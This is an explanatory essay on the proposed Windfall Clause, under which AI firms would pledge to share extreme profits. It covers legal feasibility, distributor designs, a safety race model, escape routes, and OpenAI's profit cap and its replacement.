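A firm with a one-in-five chance of a windfall in ten years would give up nearly 400 times as much by signing as the firm in the original example. The $414 billion figure is probably too low, because $5 trillion would be a larger share of a smaller economy. A firm that earned $5 trillion in today's economy would owe $774 billion a year.

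The cost looks smaller when compared with what the firm stands to gain. A 20 percent chance of $5 trillion a year, starting in ten years, is worth about $4.2 trillion today before tax. By signing, the firm gives away just under a tenth of that value, and the proportion is the same if the windfall is less likely. Investors will hardly notice the loss while the windfall is remote and makes up little of the firm's value, but they will notice once they are buying the shares mainly in the hope of a windfall.

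### Would the law allow it?

Company directors have a fiduciary duty to act in the interests of the company and its shareholders, and a promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars looks like a breach. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020), O'Keefe recalls that this worry had held the idea back for some time at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre in Oxford. He looked into the question there as an intern in 2018 and concluded it was not "a particularly hard case".

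The argument relies mainly on the law of Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies. Courts there follow the business judgment rule, under which judges do not second-guess a decision if the directors made it in good faith, informed themselves properly, had no personal stake in it and could rationally believe it was good for the company. Donations can pass this test because they earn goodwill. They must also be reasonable in size, and the courts treat the 10 percent limit on tax deductions as a guide.

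The main precedent is *Sullivan v. Hammer* (1990), a dispute over a company's donation to a museum for its chief executive's own art collection. One side valued the gift at 7 percent of the company's net income and the other at 15 to 17 percent. The court found the gift "within the range of reasonableness" and approved a settlement that included it, without deciding which valuation was correct. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the decision. The case offers encouraging but rather thin support for a windfall clause, since the court was reviewing a settlement and did not publish its opinion.

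A payment under the illustrative function might not look excessive at first, because it stays below 10 percent of pre-tax profit until the firm earns about 1.9 percent of GWP. The share then keeps rising, and a firm that earned 20 percent of GWP would give away about a third of its profit. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the firm signed, regardless of what the firm ends up paying.

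*The Windfall Clause* compares the commitment to stock options, which let an employee buy shares later at a price fixed today. In 2005, shortly after investors valued Facebook at $100 million, the company gave Mark Zuckerberg options to buy shares at six cents each. He used them in 2012 and 2013 and made more than $5.3 billion before tax. The options were a reasonable offer in 2005 because nobody knew what the shares would be worth, although a guaranteed $5.3 billion would have been absurd pay for the head of a small start-up. A windfall clause also becomes expensive only if the company does spectacularly well. But Facebook received Zuckerberg's work in return, while a signatory gets only goodwill and any benefits that follow from it.

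Goodwill could plausibly be worth $1.1 billion to a large AI firm. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38 percent lower wages than companies with a poor one, and top AI researchers are expensive. If the cost were $414 billion, directors would need a much better reason to sign. The most promising one is political protection. Governments might heavily tax or seize a firm that was about to capture several percent of world output, but they might hesitate if it had already promised to share. If the firm had a 70 percent chance of keeping its windfall without the clause, signing would break even by raising that chance to about 78 percent.

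A board could honestly believe that, and the business judgment rule gives it a lot of freedom to act on such beliefs. But at this price, the original argument that the promise is lawful because it is cheap no longer works. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that signing could breach directors' duties if windfall profits were "imminent", so the legal case is strongest for firms that are unlikely ever to pay.

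If a firm signs in time, shareholders will find the promise hard to undo. They generally have three years from signing to sue, so a challenge brought after the windfall would probably come too late. American courts tend to enforce pledges to charity even when the charity gives nothing in return. They are also reluctant to cancel a contract at the expense of an innocent third party, here the distributor.

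OpenAI and Anthropic have more freedom than an ordinary company to sign a windfall clause because both are now public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of other people the company affects. The directors could defend a windfall clause as part of that purpose, even if it cost shareholders a great deal, but this legal form does not oblige either company to sign one. Chinese company law requires every company to "bear social responsibilities", but O'Keefe and colleagues note that this provision is not enforceable and that none of them is an expert on Chinese law.

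### Who would spend the money

A body with $488 billion a year to give away would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest four criteria for designing it. Effectiveness means doing as much good as possible with each dollar. Accountability means nobody can divert the money to friends or to a favoured country. Legitimacy requires that people everywhere have some say, perhaps by electing some of the managers or having the right to sue them. The last is buy-in from firms, since the scheme is voluntary and companies will not sign up if they dislike the distributor.

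"The Windfall Clause: Distributing the Benefits of AI for the Common Good" sketches three possible distributors. One is the Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund, in which experts in fields such as public health and economics would give grants to the most cost-effective projects. Several managers would have to approve each grant, and no manager could approve one that mainly benefited their own country. The fund could also cap how much any one country receives. Usually only a state's attorney general can sue the managers of an American charity for misusing its money, and attorneys general have little incentive to do so. The fund's charter could therefore give an outside party the right to monitor the managers and take them to court.

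The Windfall Trust is closer to Bostrom's suggestion of an even split. Every living person, or perhaps every adult, would be an equal beneficiary of a trust, which could pay out the money or invest it for later. Trustees would owe legal duties to all the beneficiaries. The clause could set up several trusts in different countries to guard against a government seizing the money, and cut off any that became corrupt.

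The choice between the fund and the trust depends on why people should share the wealth. Diminishing returns favour the fund. The $488 billion would come to $59 each if divided among everyone, but $488 each if divided among the poorest billion people, and a good health programme might help them more than the cash would. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the charity evaluator GiveWell, which found that deworming and malaria prevention do more good per dollar than cash grants. Risk compensation favours the trust, because the girl in Azerbaijan still has a claim even if spending the money on malaria nets in another country would do more good. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a compromise in which projects in every country receive a set amount, possibly in proportion to population.

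The AI for Good Fund would instead pay teams, called "pods", to apply AI to problems such as disease and poor infrastructure. Governments, AI firms, development experts and elected representatives would have seats on an oversight body that creates, monitors and closes the pods. The fund would take its goals from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which governments have already agreed on, and this gives it some legitimacy without a world election. The fund would be a strange choice if food or medicine were the most useful thing to buy, because every pod has to use AI or deal with its effects.

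The need to win firms' support creates conflicts of interest in all three designs. The Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund could require grant recipients to publicise the firm's role. Signatories to the AI for Good Fund could pay part of what they owe in computing power or AI services, though O'Keefe and colleagues would allow this only when a pod asked for it. Signatories might be tempted to overvalue these contributions. The Windfall Trust could use its money to buy the firm or some of its assets. Investors would then get back part of what the firm had promised to give away, and the public would own some of the firm's machines.

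## Would firms sign and keep the promise, and what has been tried instead

A windfall clause works only if firms sign it while a windfall still looks remote and keep paying after one has made them enormously rich.

### Reasons to sign early

A firm that signs can hope for goodwill from customers and researchers, and for some protection against heavy taxes or seizure. O'Keefe and colleagues add that these benefits start on the day the firm signs, while any payments are probably decades away. Even if the benefits and payments were equal in size, the firm would gain, because money is worth more now than later.

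The political motive has a precedent. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb and began to fear criticism and nationalisation. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor refused it because he did not want people to notice how much the company was earning.

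A windfall clause could attract the same unwelcome attention, since signing one might look like a boast that the firm expects to become enormous. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that directors can safely sign only while a windfall is remote, so a signature is mild evidence that they think it is far off.

Willingness to sign should therefore fall as AI improves. In the earlier example, the cost of signing rose nearly 400-fold when the windfall became more likely and closer, and O'Keefe and colleagues call the project "time-sensitive" for this reason. Investors make the problem worse, because a rival that has not signed can offer them a larger share of any future profits. One solution is to pay the distributor in non-voting shares and let the firm sell preferred shares to new investors. That would make it easier to raise money, but those investors would be paid before the distributor.

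### How sharing the prize could make firms more careful

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, by Paolo Bova, Jonas Müller and Benjamin Harack, adds a windfall clause to the race model that Bostrom developed with two colleagues. In this model, each firm chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The firm with the highest capability minus s wins, and its s is the chance that the world avoids disaster.

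A disaster is worth 0 to every firm, winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − e. The "enmity" e measures how much firms mind losing, so at e = 0.5 a rival's safe victory is half as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the firms know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ to overtake, and its expected payoff is then the same amount. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s, where e is the level of enmity. Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as s is at most Δ/e, so the leader sets s to Δ/e, or to full safety if Δ/e is more than 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent.

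Now suppose that every firm promises to give a share t of the prize to good causes if it wins. Let d measure how much firms mind the money going to those causes, on the same scale as e. The gap between winning and losing shrinks from e to (1 − t)e. The runner-up has less reason to cut corners, so the leader can afford to be more careful:

s = Δ(1 − td) / ((1 − t)e), up to a maximum of 1.

The table applies this formula to the same race, with d = 0.2.

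| Share of the prize promised | Chance of disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Runner-up's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 28% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| About 65% | 0% | 0.87 | 0.70 |

The leader more than doubles its expected payoff by promising to give away most of the prize, because without the promise a disaster would probably destroy all of it.

Bova and colleagues also ask whether firms would sign before they know who is ahead. In their standard case, with two firms, the chance of disaster without a clause averages 23 percent. Promising the entire prize to good causes removes the danger, and firms accept this if they value giving the prize away at least 58 percent as much as keeping it. With five firms, the same formulas give a 45 percent chance of disaster, and the threshold falls to 33 percent. Firms are therefore more willing to sign when the race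 is more dangerous.

The model's results depend most on these valuations, because the clause makes the race safer only if the losing firms value what the winner donates. If firms see no value in the donations, then d = 1, the (1 − t) terms cancel, and the leader's safety stays at Δ/e however much it promises.

This also explains an apparent conflict with O'Keefe and colleagues, who expect firms to lose interest as a windfall approaches. Bova and colleagues find that firms often have a stronger reason to sign once they know who is ahead, because a close race then looks more dangerous. In their model, a firm weighs its own survival and the good its donations do, as well as its profits. A board that considers only shareholders' money is closer to d = 1, so the pessimistic prediction fits it better. In either case, a leader far enough ahead to take every safety precaution anyway has no reason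 to sign.

The model assumes that safety always slows development, that there is one winner, and that a disaster hurts every firm equally. The clause takes effect only once every competitor has signed, so no firm can benefit from a safer race without making the promise itself, but a single holdout could block the scheme.

### A prize for chief executives?

The forum writer Larks (2023), in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, argues that the clause could intensify the AI race rather than ease it. Ordinary profits belong to a broad group of shareholders, including pension savers. If the winning firm's managers decide which causes receive the windfall, the clause shifts control of that money from the shareholders to the managers. The managers could not spend it on personal luxuries, but they could spend it on political projects, which may be what a very rich person wants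 most.

Without a clause, a chief executive who owns 10 percent of the firm that earned $5 trillion has a $500 billion share of the pre-tax profit. Under the illustrative windfall function, her share falls to about $451 billion, but she might also direct $488 billion of donations, so she would control nearly twice as much money as before. If she owned only 1 percent, the money she controls would rise more than tenfold. A rival who owns some of the winner's shares through a pension fund gets less, while an opponent spends hundreds of billions on causes he may hate.

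The objection can be expressed in the model of Bova and colleagues, which assumes that firms value a donation equally whoever makes it. If each firm chooses its own causes, a winner may value its donations as highly as its profits, while the losers dislike the winner's donations as much as its profits. The gap between winning and losing then stays at e, and the clause does not make the race safer. If managers would rather control donations than earn profits for shareholders, the gap grows and the race becomes more dangerous.

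A commenter pointed out that the distributors in the original proposal are independent of the firm. Larks replied that they knew of no firm that had set up such a legally binding trust, and that managers would strongly influence its design. Board oversight would not help much, because many technology founders have extra votes or fill their boards with friends. Larks suggests that all the firms name the same beneficiaries in advance, for example by promising equal cash payments to everyone. The losers would then get as much from the windfall as anyone else, as the model requires. This is a good reason to prefer an equal trust to a discretionary fund, even if the fund could do more good per dollar.

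### Ways out of the contract

A firm that owed $488 billion a year could spend tens of billions on lawyers and still profit if they found a way out. O'Keefe and colleagues consider several ways a firm might try to escape. It might book its profits in an affiliate that never signed, so they propose binding the parent company and counting the profits of all its subsidiaries, wherever they arise. It might pay the money out as dividends first, but a company must allow for its debts before it pays dividends, and a binding windfall obligation is a debt.

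The firm might also sell its AI to a company that has not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that the sale price would count as profit, so the clause would apply to it. If two-thirds of the AI's value was owed to the distributor, two-thirds of the price would be owed too, so shareholders would gain nothing from selling.

This reply works once the windfall has arrived, but a firm could sell its AI before then. At the 10 percent discount rate used earlier, AI with a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year, starting in ten years, is worth about $212 billion today. A signatory that kept it would owe $21 billion in expected payments. If the signatory sold it for $212 billion, all of it profit, most of that would fall below the first threshold of the windfall function and the rest would be in the 1 percent bracket, so the firm would owe less than $1 billion. The rates that keep the clause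 cheap for ordinary firms therefore give signatories a reason to sell early. A contract could prevent this by forbidding the firm to sell important AI systems to anyone who refuses to take on the same promise.

All of this depends on courts still being able to make the firm pay. A firm with several percent of world output might bribe or threaten judges, or use better AI to out-argue everyone. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest choosing courts with wide reach, making the firm pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the firm in court. These measures would make a lawsuit fairer, but they would not help much against a firm that ignored the verdict. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that preserving the rule of law is too large a problem for any contract to solve.

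### Control, and the case for taxes

Even a firm that paid everything it had promised would decide how to use the most powerful technology in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues sympathise with this objection but leave it unresolved, because they were asking who should benefit from advanced AI, not who should control it.

One alternative is a fund that buys shares in AI companies, pays everyone dividends, and gives everyone votes they cannot sell. It would start sharing income and control immediately, but it would be very expensive. Companies often have defences against any buyer who acquires more than 10 or 15 percent of their shares, and Alphabet's share structure rules out a takeover. A government could force firms to hand over shares, though in the United States it might have to compensate the owners.

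Taxation is the more obvious alternative. Elected governments have a better claim than a private charity to decide how to spend the money, and stronger means of collecting it. O'Keefe and colleagues support taxes and do not intend the clause to replace them. They defend the clause mainly because a national tax would do little for people abroad.

The clause and a tax would also need careful coordination. Larks notes that the clause counts profit before tax, so a large enough tax increase could leave a signatory owing more than it earned. In the top bracket, where the firm gives away half of each extra dollar and can deduct little of it, a corporate tax rate above roughly 50 percent would take the rest. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an independent body could decide when a tax is fair and global enough to replace the clause.

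### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI's profit cap was the closest thing to a windfall clause at a leading AI company. To raise billions of dollars, OpenAI created a company controlled by its original nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). The returns to investors and employees were capped, at 100 times the investment for the first round. A person who put $10 million into that round could receive at most $1 billion, and anything more would go to the nonprofit. Bostrom's original suggestion also redirected everything above a ceiling. OpenAI expected success to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and staff.

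OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explained the worry behind the cap in 2020. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposed OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes him as saying that the company might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", and that no single group of investors should have that.

The cap was due to rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, according to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a forum post that cites press reports. At that rate, a limit of 100 times the investment would exceed 1,500 times after 15 years, and an investment that grew by less than 20 percent a year would never reach the cap.

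OpenAI then dropped the cap. In a letter published by OpenAI (2025), Altman wrote that the structure had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AI companies". He also expected to need hundreds of billions of dollars, and perhaps trillions, to supply AI to everyone. Fortune (2025) reported that he thought a more conventional structure would make it easier to raise capital and buy other companies.

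OpenAI's *Our structure* describes what replaced it in October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and other investors and current and former employees held the remaining 47 percent. The Foundation will receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, or about 17 percent a year. It appoints the company's whole board, and Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that it can veto new models.

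The new arrangement is better for the public than the old one if OpenAI does fairly well, but much worse in the extreme case that a windfall clause is meant for. Under the old structure, the nonprofit would have received only what was left after investors and employees had reached their caps. Its new stake is worth 26 percent of total returns, so the old structure would have paid it more once returns passed about 1.35 times the combined caps. If returns reached ten times the caps, the nonprofit would have received 90 percent of them, instead of 26 percent plus the extra shares.

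Altman argues that the extreme case has become unlikely because there are so many competitors. He may be right, but then the cap would have cost investors very little, and OpenAI would have had less need to remove it. The episode fits the prediction that firms become less willing to share a windfall as they need more money and success looks closer. It also shows the value of an independent distributor, which could have refused to change the terms. OpenAI owed its excess profits to the nonprofit that controlled it, so the two could agree on new terms, subject to negotiations with the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

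The Foundation has barely begun to spend its wealth. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) announced an initial $25 billion commitment to health and protection against AI's risks. At the end of 2025, the Foundation's OpenAI shares and rights to shares were worth about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, although it had held the new stake for only two months.

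### Giving the public shares

More recent proposals mostly involve shares that start paying before any windfall. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. That is a far larger percentage than the windfall function would require of a firm, but it applies to the founders' holdings, not the company's profits.

In April 2026, OpenAI published a paper proposing a public wealth fund, and by July it had reportedly offered to help start one. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* describes a gift of 1 to 5 percent of the company, which would pay returns to citizens without using taxpayers' money. White House officials had discussed the plan with OpenAI for over a year, but The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) describes the talks as still early. At the October 2025 valuation, 5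 percent of OpenAI was worth $25 billion, or about $74 for each American.

If the company paid out all its profits, a 5 percent stake would raise more money than the illustrative windfall function until those profits reached about 1.3 percent of gross world product, after which the function would raise more. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises another drawback of the stake, which is that the government would be regulating a company whose profits it shared.

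Senator Bernie Sanders went much further in June 2026 with a bill for a one-time 50 percent tax, which AI companies would pay in stock. A government that held half of a company's voting shares could influence its decisions as well as collect dividends. Bostrom has also turned to ownership, proposing in a 2025 paper on open global investment that private companies develop advanced AI and that people all over the world be able to buy their shares.

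| Scheme | Voluntary? | When does it pay? | Who benefits? | Income or control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Yes, but binding once signed | Mostly after a windfall | People worldwide | Income |
| OpenAI's profit cap | Yes | After investors reach their limits | Causes the nonprofit chooses | Both, through the nonprofit |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | Yes | Now | Causes the Foundation chooses | Both, through the Foundation |
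| Anthropic founders' pledge | Yes | When the founders give | Causes the donors choose | Income |
| OpenAI's proposed gift of shares | Yes | Once the fund exists | Americans | Mainly income |
| Sanders's bill | No | Once it becomes law | Americans | Both, if the shares carry votes |
| Open global investment | Yes | When companies pay dividends or shares rise | Anyone who can buy shares | Both, if the shares carry votes |

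The Windfall Clause comes closest to meeting the common good principle, if its money goes to a global distributor. The equal trust in the 2020 proposal is the only design here that would give every person their own claim. A nonprofit called the Windfall Trust now works on ways to share the gains from AI, but it can distribute only what firms or governments agree to hand over.

The OpenAI Foundation's mission is to benefit everyone, but no individual can demand a share. If it divided its $167 billion equally among the world's population, each person would receive a one-time payment of about $20. The founders' pledge could help people anywhere, but it doesn't guarantee anyone anything.

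The American schemes fail the test unless they also pay people abroad. Open global investment lets people in other countries buy shares, but it leaves out those with no savings, who have the most to gain from a share. Their governments could buy shares for them, but a government too poor to invest before the transition would have no dividends to pass on after it.
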